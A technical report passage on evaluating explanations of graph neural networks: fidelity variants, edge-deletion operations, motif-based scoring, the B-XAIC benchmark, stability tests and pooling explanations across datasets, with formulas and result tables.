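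The deletions can also reveal the label. An explainer that removes edges from one part of mutagenic molecules and from another part of harmless ones leaves gaps that a retrained network can learn to recognise. Accuracy then stays high because of the gaps, and the explainer gets too low a score. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) raise this objection in *F-Fidelity* to ROAR ("remove and retrain"), the method for images that GInX-Eval extends to graphs.

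Each fine-tuning run of a GIN took between 24 and 225 seconds, depending on the dataset. With ten removal levels and five random seeds, the slowest dataset takes about three hours per explainer, plus the time to explain every training graph. Amara and colleagues therefore propose GInX-Eval as a check on other metrics, not for routine use.

### Random partial deletion

Robust Fidelity leaves the network alone and makes the damage smaller. Let $E_\alpha$ be an operation that keeps each edge of a subgraph with probability $\alpha$, independently of the others. With $R$ as the explanation and $G \setminus R$ as the rest of the graph, the two scores are

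$$\mathrm{Fid}_{\alpha_1,+} = \mathbb{E}\big[P(y \mid G) - P(y \mid G \setminus E_{\alpha_1}(R))\big]$$

$$\mathrm{Fid}_{\alpha_2,-} = \mathbb{E}\big[P(y \mid G) - P(y \mid R \cup E_{\alpha_2}(G\setminus R))\big]$$

The method averages over random samples, 50 by default. Setting $\alpha_1 = 1$ and $\alpha_2 = 0$ gives ordinary fidelity. With the recommended values of 0.1 and 0.9, each sample loses about a tenth of the edges in the explanation or a tenth of the remaining edges. In a graph with 30 edges, ten of them in the explanation, ordinary Fidelity+ deletes ten edges, while the robust version deletes about one per sample. Ordinary Fidelity− deletes twenty edges, and its robust version deletes about two per sample.

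To test the scores, Zheng and colleagues (2023) made explanations of known quality by removing edges from an annotated motif and adding edges from elsewhere. They correlated each score with the number of edits separating the explanation from the motif. Fidelity+ should fall as the number of edits rises, so its ideal rank correlation is −1.

| Network and dataset | Ordinary Fidelity+ | Robust Fidelity+ |
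|---|---|---|
| GCN, Tree-Cycles | 0.23 | −0.99 |
| GCN, Tree-Grid | 0.10 | −1.00 |
| GCN, BA-2Motifs | −0.92 | −1.00 |
| GCN, Mutagenicity | −0.19 | −1.00 |
| GIN, Tree-Cycles | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| GIN, Tree-Grid | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GIN, BA-2Motifs | −0.84 | −1.00 |
| GIN, Mutagenicity | −1.00 | −1.00 |

For GIN on Tree-Grid, both scores rank the explanations in exactly the wrong order. Zheng and colleagues suspect that GIN generalises poorly on this task, but its test accuracy was 97%. The network may instead be accurate without using the grid's edges as expected. The test assumes that a network relies on the annotated motif, so a correlation of −1 shows agreement with the annotation and supports faithfulness only where that assumption is true.

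The choice of $\alpha_1$ also matters. On Tree-Cycles with a GCN, the correlation for Robust Fidelity+ became positive once $\alpha_1$ exceeded 0.2. Very light deletion also handles redundant edges poorly. If an explanation contains two edges and either is enough for the prediction, sampling with $\alpha_1 = 0.1$ removes both only 1% of the time. The score is then close to 0, even though deleting the whole explanation would change the prediction.

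Robust Fidelity took between 4 and 17 times as long as ordinary fidelity, and at most about five minutes per dataset. It requires only the network's outputs and is the only one of the three repairs that evaluates the original network.

### Fine-tuning with random deletion

Light deletion helps only if the network can tolerate it, and some networks can't. In *F-Fidelity*, a ResNet (a standard image classifier) fell from 73% accuracy to 42% when 10% of the pixels were blanked at random. The method therefore combines random deletion with fine-tuning. It makes a copy of the network and trains it on inputs with random gaps:

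$$L = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell\big(f(X - P_\beta \odot X),\, Y\big)\big]$$

$P_\beta$ is a random mask that removes up to a fraction $\beta$ of the input, and $\ell$ is the usual training loss. Because the removed parts don't depend on any explainer, they can't encode the label the way an explainer's choices can. After fine-tuning, the ResNet kept its 73% accuracy with a tenth of the pixels missing.

The evaluation then deletes random parts of the explanation or of the rest, but never more than the copy has learned to handle. For an input with $n$ elements and an explanation of size $s$, the fractions to delete are

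$$\alpha^+ = \min\Big(\alpha^+_{\text{orig}},\ \frac{\beta n}{s}\Big), \qquad \alpha^- = \min\Big(\alpha^-_{\text{orig}},\ \frac{\beta n}{n-s}\Big)$$

The defaults are 0.5 for both original fractions and 0.1 for $\beta$. With 100 elements, 30 of them in the explanation, half the explanation would be 15 elements, but the cap allows only 10. When the cap applies, it also penalises padding, for the same reason that Azzolin and colleagues' fixed-number deletion does.

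Zheng and colleagues (2024) tested the method by adding increasing amounts of noise to an explanation and checking whether the scores fell as the noise increased. For Grad-CAM explanations of the ResNet, the correlation between noise and the score for removing important pixels should have been −1. It was 0.81 for ordinary fidelity, 0.99 for ROAR, 0.20 for Robust Fidelity and −0.60 for F-Fidelity. On text, where the networks tolerated missing words well, ordinary fidelity worked about as well as the alternatives. It therefore makes sense to measure how much accuracy a network loses under random deletion before choosing a score.

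These experiments covered images, time series and text, but not graphs. Deleting 10% of a molecule's bonds can split it into pieces, so it may do more harm than blanking 10% of an image, and a copy may have to change more to cope with it. The concern is that the copy may then behave less like the original network. In the image experiments, a larger $\beta$ made the copy more robust, but its predictions agreed less often with the original's. Zheng and colleagues also found that Grad-CAM heat maps from the two networks looked similar, which is weak evidence that both networks use the same features.

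F-Fidelity took about 67 minutes and ROAR about 123 for two explainers on a dataset of 100,000 training images. Each further explainer adds about nine minutes with F-Fidelity and about an hour with ROAR, because F-Fidelity fine-tunes only once.

| Score | Network it evaluates | What it deletes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fidelity | The original | The whole explanation, or everything else |
| Robust Fidelity | The original | A random tenth of either part |
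| F-Fidelity | One fine-tuned copy, shared by all explainers | A random portion of either part, up to a tenth of the input |
| GInX-Eval | A different fine-tuned network for each explainer and removal level | The top-scoring edges |

Fine-tuning makes the altered graphs more like the data the network has been trained on, but it also changes the network under study. Robust Fidelity tests a claim about one particular trained network more directly, as long as that network stays accurate when a few edges are deleted at random.

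### Two operations called "removing an edge"

Even with the original network and a fixed set of edges, the result can depend on how the software deletes them. Di Mauro and colleagues distinguish two operations. Structural deletion removes the edge from the graph, and the network recomputes everything that depends on the edges, such as node degrees and attention weights. Message suppression sets the message along the edge to zero and leaves those quantities unchanged.

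Their example is a node that averages the messages from its three neighbours, so each message has weight 1/3. If structural deletion removes two of the edges, the remaining neighbour's message has weight 1. If message suppression silences the same two edges instead, the remaining message still has weight 1/3.

The two operations can even push the result in opposite directions. Suppose the messages are 1, 1 and 4, and the first two edges go:

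| Rule for combining messages | Intact graph | Structural deletion | Message suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 2 | 4 | 1.33 |
| Sum with weights of 1, as in GIN | 6 | 4 | 4 |

With averaging, structural deletion doubles the node's input, while message suppression reduces it by a third. With the plain sum, the two operations agree.

GCN weights depend on node degrees, so the nitro group from the start of the report shows a milder version of the effect. Each oxygen's message to the nitrogen has weight $1/\sqrt{8} \approx 0.35$. Deleting the bond between the nitrogen and the ring carbon lowers the nitrogen's count from 4 to 3, which raises the oxygens' weights to $1/\sqrt{6} \approx 0.41$. Testing the carbon bond by deleting it would therefore also measure the effect of stronger messages from the oxygens, while message suppression leaves their weights at 0.35.

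Di Mauro and colleagues prove that the two operations give identical outputs if every layer meets two conditions and the final prediction depends only on the node vectors:

- Adding a message of zero doesn't change the combined message. This is true of a sum but not of an average, which divides by the number of messages.
- The weight on each message doesn't depend on which other edges exist.

The proof goes layer by layer. In the first layer, both operations start from the same node features, so the surviving edges carry the same messages with the same weights. The silenced edges add only zeros, so every node gets the same new vector, and the same argument applies to the next layer. GIN meets both conditions, while GCN and GAT fail the second.

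When the messages are summed, the gap at node $v$ in the first layer is

$$\Delta_v = \sum_{(u,v)\in E\setminus U} \big[c_{uv}(E\setminus U) - c_{uv}(E)\big]\,\psi(x_u)$$

where $E$ is the set of all edges, $U$ the set of removed ones, $c_{uv}$ the weight and $\psi(x_u)$ the message. The sum runs only over edges that survive. The disagreement thus comes entirely from edges that nobody chose to remove. In the averaging example, it is $(1 - 1/3) \times 4 \approx 2.67$, the difference between 4 and 1.33.

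Even with fixed weights, removing an edge's message changes the receiving node's vector and every message that node later sends. Tai, Liu and colleagues (2026) traced a side effect of this in *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It*. When they applied a self-explaining network to its own explanation, some edges, mostly outside the planted motif, got new scores because the surrounding messages had changed.

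### Building and testing with different operations

The choice of operation arises twice, because many explainers alter the graph while computing their scores and the fidelity test alters it again. PyTorch Geometric's version of GNNExplainer, for example, uses message suppression, multiplying each message by its mask value after the weights have been computed. If a researcher then tests the result by structural deletion, the test measures the effect of a different change from the one the explainer used.

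To measure how much this matters, Di Mauro and colleagues built two versions of Integrated Gradients. One puts the gate on each edge before the network computes degrees or attention, and the other puts it on the finished message. They tested each version's ranking of the edges with both kinds of deletion, removing the top 10% to 50% of edges in steps and recording the fall in the class's logit, its score before conversion to a probability. The fidelity of the ranking, $F$, is the area under the curve of this fall against the share of edges removed.

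Writing S for structural deletion and M for message suppression, with the operation used to build the ranking first and the one used to test it second, the comparisons are

$$C_S = F_{SS} - F_{MS}, \qquad C_M = F_{MM} - F_{SM}, \qquad D = C_S + C_M$$

$C_S$ is positive if the structural ranking does better under structural deletion, and $C_M$ is positive if the message ranking does better under message suppression. If $D$ is not 0, the gap between the rankings depends on the test.

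The study covered nine graph-classification datasets, four synthetic and five real, and three architectures: GIN, GCN and GATv2 (a later version of GAT). For each combination of dataset and architecture tested, Di Mauro and colleagues trained networks with two to five layers, using ten random seeds per depth, and explained up to 50 test graphs per network. They excluded the GCN and GATv2 networks for one toxicity dataset because these predicted the same class for almost every molecule. That left eight combinations with GCN, three with GATv2, and nine with GIN, which served as controls.

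On all nine GIN controls, the two operations agreed to within 0.00001, as expected from the proof. On the other architectures, $D$ was positive in 10 of 11 combinations, and for all ten seeds in each of those 10. In nine of the 11, each ranking did better than the other under the operation used to build it. The table shows three of these nine and both exceptions.

| Dataset and network | $C_S$ | $C_M$ | $D$ |
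|---|---|---|---|
| BA-MultiShapes, GCN | 1.49 | 1.63 | 3.12 |
| Mutagenicity, GCN | 0.89 | 0.22 | 1.11 |
| Mutagenicity, GATv2 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.28 |
| Synth-Dist, GCN | −0.11 | 1.24 | 1.13 |
| BA-2Motifs, GCN | −0.55 | 0.29 | −0.26 |

On Synth-Dist, where the task is to judge the distance between two planted houses, the message ranking did better under both tests, but by a much larger margin under message suppression. On BA-2Motifs, the interval for $D$ included 0. The estimate was 0.43 with two layers and −0.92 with four, so the average combines opposite results.

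Unsurprisingly, a ranking does best on the kind of change that produced it. In these nine combinations, the choice of test alone decided which ranking won, so someone comparing two explainers could get a winner that reflects a software default.

Other choices also affected the result. When Di Mauro and colleagues measured the change in probability instead of the logit, BA-2Motifs showed a clear positive $D$, while SPMotif, another synthetic dataset, no longer did. Their main analysis also treated the two directions of an edge separately, so a test could remove the message from a carbon to a nitrogen but keep the one going back. When they scored and removed both directions together, each ranking performed best under its own operation in all 11 combinations.

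### The GNNExplainer check

Di Mauro and colleagues repeated the comparison with GNNExplainer, using 100 optimisation steps and five random restarts per graph. They first took the rankings from PyTorch Geometric's mask and tested each one with both message suppression and structural deletion. The fidelity of the same ranking differed clearly between the two tests in 7 of 11 combinations, and was higher under message suppression in five of them and under structural deletion in two. On BA-2Motifs, message suppression gave higher fidelity for the logit but lower fidelity for the probability.

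They then built a second mask that acts before the network computes degrees or attention. Each mask won under its own operation in only four of the 11 combinations, compared with nine for Integrated Gradients.

This second result is hard to interpret because restarts on the same graph often gave weakly correlated rankings. In a separate pilot, the rankings still hadn't reliably settled after 1,600 steps. Di Mauro and colleagues call the analysis exploratory and didn't correct it for the number of comparisons. The analysis does show that the fidelity of a given GNNExplainer ranking can depend on how the test removes edges, but not whether the method generally favours one operation, since another set of restarts might have produced different rankings.

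### Choosing an operation

The right operation depends on the question. Structural deletion fits when researchers want to know what a network would predict had two users never replied to each other, because the relation itself would be absent. Message suppression is better for testing whether the network uses the information that passes between them, since it leaves the other messages' weights unchanged. When the question doesn't determine which operation to use, Di Mauro and colleagues recommend testing both. They also ask researchers to report the operation, the target class, the output measured and whether the two directions of an edge count as one unit.

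Structural deletion and message suppression can both cause distribution shift. Deletion can create chemically impossible molecules, and suppression can put the network into internal states that never occurred in training.

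## Checks against known patterns and across repeated runs

Researchers also check explanations in two ways that don't depend on deleting edges. They compare an explanation with the pattern they already believe is the right answer, which measures plausibility, or compare explanations across repeated runs or slightly different graphs, which measures stability. Neither check measures faithfulness directly.

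### Scoring against a planted motif

Luo and colleagues compare explanations with a known pattern by treating the task as edge classification. Edges inside the planted motif are positive, all others are negative, and the explainer's scores serve as the predictions. The usual summary is the AUC, and GNNExplainer's original accuracy figures were also based on it.

When the motif is a small part of the graph, the AUC can be high even if the top-ranked edges are all wrong. Suppose 6 of 200 edges belong to the motif, and an explainer ranks six other edges first, followed by the six motif edges. The AUC is 188/194, or 0.97. Average precision penalizes this error more. For each motif edge, it takes the share of motif edges among all edges ranked at or above it, then averages these shares, which gives only 0.35 here. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (Himmelhuber et al., 2021) identifies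 common pitfalls in evaluation metrics, in generating synthetic data and in presenting explanations. Presentation matters because keeping only the edges above a cut-off can change the predicted label, so the subgraph a user sees may not support the prediction it is meant to explain.

A low score is also ambiguous, because the network, rather than the explanation, may depart from the expected pattern. *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* (Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer, 2021) makes this its central objection to motif scoring.

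### Networks that don't use the motif as expected

A network's prediction may depend on only part of the motif. The house in BA-Shapes is a square with a triangle on top, six edges in all. Suppose a network recognises the house by its triangle alone. If an explainer gives the triangle's three edges a high score and every other edge the same low score, it has found edges sufficient for the prediction, but its AUC is only 0.75.

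A network may instead use something correlated with the motif. Fontanesi, Micheli and Podda (2024), in *XAI and Bias of Deep Graph Networks*, found such a shortcut in BA-2Motifs, where each graph contains either a house or a five-node cycle. The house has one more edge than the cycle, so the average number of neighbours per node is 2.08 in every graph with a house and 2.00 in every graph with a cycle. A network can therefore use this average to classify every graph correctly without recognising either shape.

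The study trained three architectures to perfect accuracy: GIN, another convolutional network called GC, and GESN, a recursive network whose message-passing weights stay at their starting values. It then scored Integrated Gradients explanations against two possible right answers: the motif, and the nodes with more than three neighbours, which push the average up.

| AUC on BA-2Motifs | Motif as the right answer | Well-connected nodes as the right answer |
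|---|---|---|
| GESN | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| GIN | 1.00 | 0.41 |
| GC | 0.89 | 0.96 |

The explanations of GESN look mediocre when compared only with the motif, but they perfectly match the other rule, which is based on average degree. Fontanesi and colleagues found the same shortcut in two more of the four datasets they tested. In those two, Integrated Gradients also matched the well-connected nodes perfectly for GIN, and they suspect that gradients favour such nodes whenever the node features carry no information. The match could then come from the explainer rather than the network. Graphs in which the motif and the average degree indicate different classes would provide a more direct test.

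A network can also recognise a class by the absence of another pattern. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, a 2023 review of explanation methods, summarises an example from Faber and colleagues in which the network's bias terms, the constants it adds to its scores, make one motif unnecessary. Suppose each graph contains either motif A or motif B, and the network computes the probability of class B as $\sigma(10b-5)$, where $b$ is 1 if motif B is present and 0 otherwise. Without B, this probability is 0.007, so class A gets 0.993, and deleting motif A changes neither number. An explainer that highlights A would look perfect under motif scoring, even though the network doesn't use A.

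Motif scoring can also reward methods that ignore the network. In node classification, the motif usually surrounds the target node, so choosing the nearest nodes can recover much of it. Faber and colleagues responded with synthetic datasets designed to avoid such problems, including one for negative evidence. *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) later introduced ShapeGGen, which generates graphs with planted explanations. Existing explainers failed on these graphs when the planted explanation was large.

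Some evidence supports motif scoring. *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* reports that, on BA-Shapes, Tree-Cycles and a molecular dataset, scores against the motif have a strong positive correlation with a combined score for necessity and sufficiency. Motif scoring can therefore be reasonable for ranking explainers when the network has learned the expected rule. Accuracy alone doesn't establish that the network has learned this rule, as the three perfect classifiers on BA-2Motifs show.

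### Carbon rings in the mutagenicity molecules

For real molecules, researchers disagree about which explanations are correct. Ying and colleagues presented an explanation containing a carbon ring as a success. Luo and colleagues counted only the NO₂ and NH₂ groups as correct, because carbon rings occur in both classes. By their standard, a GNNExplainer explanation that contained carbon rings and part of a nitro group was a partial failure.

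The choice can reverse a ranking. For example, suppose a molecule has 20 bonds, of which six form a ring and two are the nitrogen–oxygen bonds of a nitro group. One explainer ranks the ring bonds first, then the nitro bonds, then the other bonds. Another ranks the nitro bonds first and gives all the others the same score.

| AUC | Only the nitro group counts | The ring counts too |
|---|---|---|
| Ring first, then nitro group | 0.67 | 1.00 |
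| Nitro group only | 1.00 | 0.63 |

Although a ring by itself doesn't separate the classes, a network may still use it. If the network predicts "mutagenic" only for a nitro group attached to a ring, breaking the ring changes the prediction, and a faithful explanation must include the ring. Another network with the same accuracy may respond to any nitro group. We can't tell from chemistry which rule a particular network uses. Comparing its predictions for nitro groups on rings and on chains would be more informative.

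Amino groups correlate only weakly with the label in this dataset, so a network could reasonably ignore them. Both standards would then give a lower score to an explainer that correctly showed this.

### B-XAIC

Proszewska, Danel and Rymarczyk (2025), in *B-XAIC Dataset*, avoid disputes of this kind by computing the labels from the molecules' structure. They took 50,000 molecules from ChEMBL, a public database of drug-like compounds, and defined seven yes-or-no tasks. The network must say whether a molecule contains:

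- boron
- phosphorus
- a halogen (fluorine, chlorine, bromine or iodine)
- an indole, which is a benzene ring fused to a five-membered ring containing nitrogen
- any of the PAINS patterns, which often cause false positives in drug screening
- more than four rings
- a ring with more than six atoms

B-XAIC also covers molecules without a pattern to find. Luo and colleagues had to leave these out and scored only mutagenic molecules, because the others had no agreed pattern. For example, if a molecule has no boron, no atom is more relevant than any other to the answer "no boron", so no atom's score should stand out. An explanation passes if none of its scores is an outlier, meaning more than 1.5 times the interquartile range below the lower quartile or above the upper one. When the pattern is present, the benchmark uses the AUC.

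The table shows averages over the tasks for GIN, the most accurate network. The averages for bonds exclude the three tasks about single atoms. Guided backpropagation is a gradient method that passes back only positive signals.

| Method | Atoms: share passing when nothing should stand out | Atoms: AUC when a pattern is present | Bonds: share passing | Bonds: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 0.41 | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.65 |
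| Plain gradients | 0.52 | 0.82 | 0.33 | 0.61 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.39 | 0.72 | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| PGExplainer | – | – | 0.05 | 0.37 |

Gradient methods were best at finding the relevant atoms, but they often highlighted something in molecules without a pattern. GNNExplainer did better on those molecules, but only about as well as random scores would. The average molecule has about 35 atoms, and random scores from a normal distribution would contain no outlier in roughly three out of four molecules of that size. GNNExplainer's AUC on atoms was also close to 0.5, which is what random scores would produce.

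The overall ranking averages the two scores, which are more useful separately. An explainer that gave every atom the same score would pass every test where nothing should stand out and have an AUC of 0.5, for an average of 0.75. That is higher than the 0.67 averaged by plain gradients, the best method in the comparison.

Proszewska and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee that a network bases its predictions on the intended pattern. This is hardly a concern for boron, where GIN's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 99.96 out of 100. It is more of a concern for the ring-size task, where GIN scored about 93. Only 5.5% of the molecules have a large ring, so a classifier that always predicted "no" would score about 92 if the F1 score is weighted by class size. If explanations on this task are poor, it may be because the network has barely learned the task.

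Networks that made better predictions also tended to have better explanations when a pattern was present, especially for PAINS. The link may be weaker within a single network. In *Explainable Graph Neural Networks Under Fire*, Li, Geisler and colleagues (2025) found that PGExplainer recovered planted patterns about as well for wrongly classified nodes as for correctly classified ones.

### Stability when the graph changes slightly

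Agarwal, Zitnik and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Probing GNN Explainers*, provided the first theoretical analysis of how stable these explanations are. They call an explanation $E_u$ of node $u$ stable if

$$D(E_u, E_{u'}) \le \delta$$

where $u'$ is a copy of the node with slightly changed features or a few rewired edges, $D$ is the distance between the two explanations and $\delta$ is a very small number. For plain gradients, they derive the bound

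$$\|\nabla_{x_{u'}} f - \nabla_{x_u} f\|_p \le \gamma\,\|x_{u'} - x_u\|_p$$

in which $\gamma$ depends on the network's weights and on how far its prediction moves. Networks with larger weights can thus have less stable gradients. The theorem assumes an activation function whose output can't change faster than a fixed rate, but this doesn't seem to be enough. ReLU meets the condition, yet its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero, so a tiny change in a feature can change the gradient abruptly.

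The experiments compared seven explainers and two random baselines on nine datasets, including the citation network Ogbn-arxiv, keeping the top 25% of edges or features. Unfaithfulness here is the average difference between the network's output on the full input and its output on the explanation, taken over the node and its altered copies. GraphMask, which Schlichtkrull and colleagues presented in the same paper as the counting task, trains a small network to decide which edges can be removed.

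| Method | Instability | Unfaithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| GraphMask | 0.125 | 0.586 |
| PGM-Explainer | 0.270 | 0.413 |
| GraphLIME | 0.374 | 0.260 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.376 | 0.430 |
| Random edges | 0.378 | 0.431 |

GraphMask was the most stable of the nine methods and the least faithful. GraphLIME was the most faithful, but its explanations were three times as unstable as GraphMask's. GraphMask did best on both properties in a dataset about credit defaults, so the two don't always conflict. However, a method can be stable simply because its output hardly depends on the details of the prediction.

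GNNExplainer scored almost the same as random edges on both measures. Two explanations that each keep a random quarter of the edges disagree on $2 \times 0.25 \times 0.75 = 37.5\%$ of all edges on average, very close to GNNExplainer's instability of 0.376. The small change to the graph may not be the cause of this instability, because GNNExplainer starts from new random values on each run. A fair test would also measure how much two runs on the unchanged graph disagree.

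In *GNNX-BENCH*, Kosan, Verma and colleagues (2023) separately measured how much explanations change when edges are added or deleted, when the explainer's random seed changes and when the network's architecture changes. They measured stability with the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of edges that two explanations share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Two ten-edge explanations that share eight edges have a similarity of 8/12, or 0.67.

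All the methods they tested had stability problems on noisy graphs. When they altered node features in two datasets, GNNExplainer was the least stable of four methods. PGExplainer has an advantage in such tests because it applies one trained network to both versions of a graph instead of starting a new search for each.

Jaccard values also need a baseline. Two random sets of ten edges have an average similarity of about 0.2 in a graph with 30 edges, but about 0.7 in a graph with 12. A value of 0.67 is well above chance for the larger graph but no better than chance for the smaller one.

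### Deliberate changes that keep the prediction

Tests with random noise can miss weaknesses that a deliberate change exposes. Li and colleagues looked for small sets of edges to add or remove that would change a node's PGExplainer explanation but not its predicted label. They used seven synthetic datasets from ShapeGGen and measured the Jaccard similarity between the explanation and the planted pattern.

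Changing an average of three to seven edges lowered this similarity by 0.09 to 0.27, depending on the dataset, but changed at most 0.2% of the predicted labels. On one dataset, the similarity fell from 0.64 to 0.38. The same altered graphs also misled explainers that the search hadn't targeted. For example, GNNExplainer's similarity on that dataset fell from 0.71 to 0.40.

By contrast, 15 random changes had almost no effect on six of the seven datasets, probably in part because most random changes in a large graph fall outside the target node's neighbourhood. When Li and colleagues instead randomly rewired 16 edges near the target, the similarity fell by 0.29 to 0.60, but 16% to 27% of the labels also changed.

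The network's computation may have changed even when the predicted label didn't. The deliberate changes moved the probability of the predicted class by 0.09 to 0.16 on average, so some change in the explanation may have been correct. The planted pattern may also no longer be the whole reason for the prediction once new edges are added nearby. Still, the results are a reason for caution when relying on explanations of graphs that other people can edit, such as social networks.

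The experiment also shows that cosine similarity, a common measure of stability, can mislead. On the dataset where PGExplainer lost the most accuracy, the cosine similarity between its scores before and after the deliberate changes was 0.975. With random changes, the similarity was only 0.945, although the explanations matched the planted pattern as well as before. A measure that compares all scores at once can stay high even when the scores of the few edges that matter change a lot.

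### Applying a network to its own explanation

Tai and colleagues studied a form of instability in self-explaining networks. Such a network produces a mask $M^{(1)}$ for a graph, and then a second mask $M^{(2)}$ when it receives the masked graph as input. The network is self-inconsistent if the two masks differ. This instability involves neither noise nor a new random start.

They hypothesise that the network gives some edges a fixed positive or negative signal and leaves the scores of the others to depend on their surroundings. To test this, they compared the change in each edge's score with the changes in neighbouring edges' scores. With a weak size penalty, the two were related mainly for edges outside the planted motif. With the strongest penalty, the scores of the motif's edges also became sensitive to their surroundings, and accuracy fell to 81%, from at least 95% under weak penalties.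 A strong penalty on explanation size can therefore make the scores of even the important edges unstable.

They use the disagreement to correct the scores:

$$\tilde m_{ij} = \max\big(0,\ (1-\eta\,|m^{(1)}_{ij} - m^{(2)}_{ij}|)\; m^{(1)}_{ij}\big)$$

With $\eta = 1$, an edge that scores 0.8 and then 0.4 drops to 0.48, while one that scores 0.7 both times stays at 0.7 and now ranks higher. The correction improved the AUC against the annotated pattern in all 16 combinations of four network designs and four datasets, by up to 3.9 percentage points. Its effect on Fidelity− was mixed. For a GAT on Mutagenicity, Fidelity− rose from 0.4% to 1.2%, which is slightly worse. The correction therefore reliably improves plausibility, but not faithfulness. The study covered only self-explaining networks, so it doesn't show whether the same correction would help GNNExplainer.

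### Retrained networks and equally good explanations

Explanations can also change when researchers retrain the network, but this doesn't necessarily indicate a flaw in the explainer. GIN and GESN both classified BA-2Motifs perfectly, apparently using different rules, so faithful explanations of the two networks should differ. Identical explanations would be stable but wrong for at least one network.

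Tai and colleagues compare their correction with Explanation Ensemble, a method that treats disagreement between independently trained networks as a sign of unreliable edges. Using five networks adds about 400% to the computation, compared with 4% to 6% for a second pass through one network. The ensemble favours edges the networks agree on and may leave out something that only one of them uses.

Even for a single network, different explanations may be equally good, for example when a graph contains two redundant motifs. If an explainer returns the first motif in ten of twenty runs and the second in the other ten, the average Jaccard similarity between runs is only 0.47, because 90 of the 190 pairs of runs match exactly and the other 100 have no overlap. Averaging the runs would give both motifs a score of 0.5 and hide the redundancy, but listing the distinct explanations and how often each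 occurs would preserve it.

On two of their datasets, Kosan and colleagues found that noise changed the explanations, but for some methods the explanations remained about as sufficient as before, which is consistent with redundancy. Di Mauro and colleagues got weakly correlated rankings when they restarted GNNExplainer, which suggests a less favourable cause of instability, that the search hadn't finished.

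Researchers can help separate the two causes by testing each run's explanation on the original network. If many of the explanations fail to preserve the prediction, redundancy doesn't fully account for the differences between runs. Even explanations that all preserve it may be incomplete. In the counting task of Schlichtkrull and colleagues, different runs could each return a different black edge, and none would show that the network also counts the blue edges.

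## The inference from single graphs to a dataset, premise by premise

Researchers who want to describe a whole dataset usually explain many graphs and look for what the explanations have in common. Luo and colleagues point out that explanations made one at a time don't give a general picture of a model across a population, so researchers need to combine them. The simplest way is to average them. *Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2025), a survey of dementia research that treats brains as graphs, describes averaging importance scores to find brain regions that matter throughout a dataset rather than in one patient.

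Written out in full, the argument has three statements:

1. The explanations of $N$ graphs highlight pattern $P$.
2. Therefore, the network relies on $P$ to predict class $c$.
3. Therefore, $P$ marks class $c$ in the data.

For example, if explanations of 500 molecules highlight nitro groups, someone might infer that the network relies on nitro groups, and then that nitro groups mark mutagenic compounds. The first inference depends on premises 1 to 6 below, and the second depends on premise 7.

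### Premise 1: each attribution is faithful

Pooling can make up for some errors in single explanations. Suppose the score of the nitro group in graph $i$ is

$$a_i = t_i + b + e_i$$

where $t_i$ is the score that a perfectly faithful explanation would give, $b$ is an error that all the explanations share, and $e_i$ is a random error that is independent from graph to graph. If the random errors have a standard deviation of $s$, their average over $N$ graphs has a standard deviation of $s/\sqrt N$. With $s = 0.3$, that is 0.03 for 100 graphs and 0.003 for 10,000. But if $b = 0.1$, the average is too high by 0.1 however many graphs there are, and a large sample only makes the wrong number look precise.

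The counting task of Schlichtkrull and colleagues shows how explanations can share an error. GNNExplainer kept one black edge and dropped the blue ones, so even a million such explanations would suggest that the network ignores blue edges, although it counts them. PGExplainer has a different weakness, seen earlier in the example with two distant motifs. Huang and colleagues call an explainer local if its decision about each node depends only on the node's neighbourhood, and they argue that local explainers can't accurately recover the patterns when a class has several, such as NO₂ or NH₂.

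One check is to run faithfulness tests on the pooled graphs and compare the results with those of random explanations. *On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes a similar comparison in its benchmark, measuring whether the highlighted parts of a graph support the prediction better than random evidence does. This test would not expose the error in the counting task, because a black edge does support "more black" better than a random edge. Repeating the whole analysis on a network trained with shuffled labels also helps. If the same pattern stands out there, it probably comes from the explainer or the architecture.

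Many claims based on pooled explanations are comparisons between classes, and an error cancels out of a comparison if it is the same in both classes. If nitro groups average 0.6 in one class and 0.4 in the other, and both figures are too high by 0.1, the difference of 0.2 is still correct. In the counting task, the error differs between classes because GNNExplainer could drop every edge when the answer was "not more black".

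### Premise 2: scores are comparable across graphs

As noted earlier, GNNExplainer's mask values have no common scale across graphs. Banfi, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought*, who apply the method to graphs of language models' reasoning steps, therefore divide each node's mask value by the average for its graph:

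$$\tilde m_i = \frac{m_i}{\frac1n \sum_{u=1}^{n} m_u}$$

A result above 1 means the node scored above its graph's average. The division removes differences in overall level between graphs, but some of these may be real.

| Mask values in a graph of four nodes | After division by the mean |
|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 3.0, 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 |

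A node with a mask value of 0.9 has a normalised score of 3.0 in the first graph and 1.0 in the second, where the prediction may depend on every node. Normalisation gives the second and third graphs identical scores, although the mask kept almost everything in one and almost nothing in the other. The normalised score also depends on graph size. If one node has a mask value of 0.9 and all others have 0.1, its normalised score is 5.0 in a graph of ten nodes and 7.9 in a graph of sixty, so an average over both graphs gives more weight to the larger one.

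The correction needed depends on the quantity being compared. *Overcoming Shortcut Learning in Graph Neural Networks through Active Explanation Guidance* (Younesian, Azzolin and colleagues, 2026) uses entropy to measure how evenly importance is spread over a graph. It divides the entropy by the logarithm of the number of nodes, so a perfectly even spread gives 1 in a graph of any size. This makes the concentration of explanations comparable across graphs, but not the scores of individual nodes.

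Researchers can test whether a finding depends on the scale by repeating the analysis with raw scores, normalised scores and ranks within each graph. If $P$ stands out with only one of the three, the finding may result from the choice of scale.

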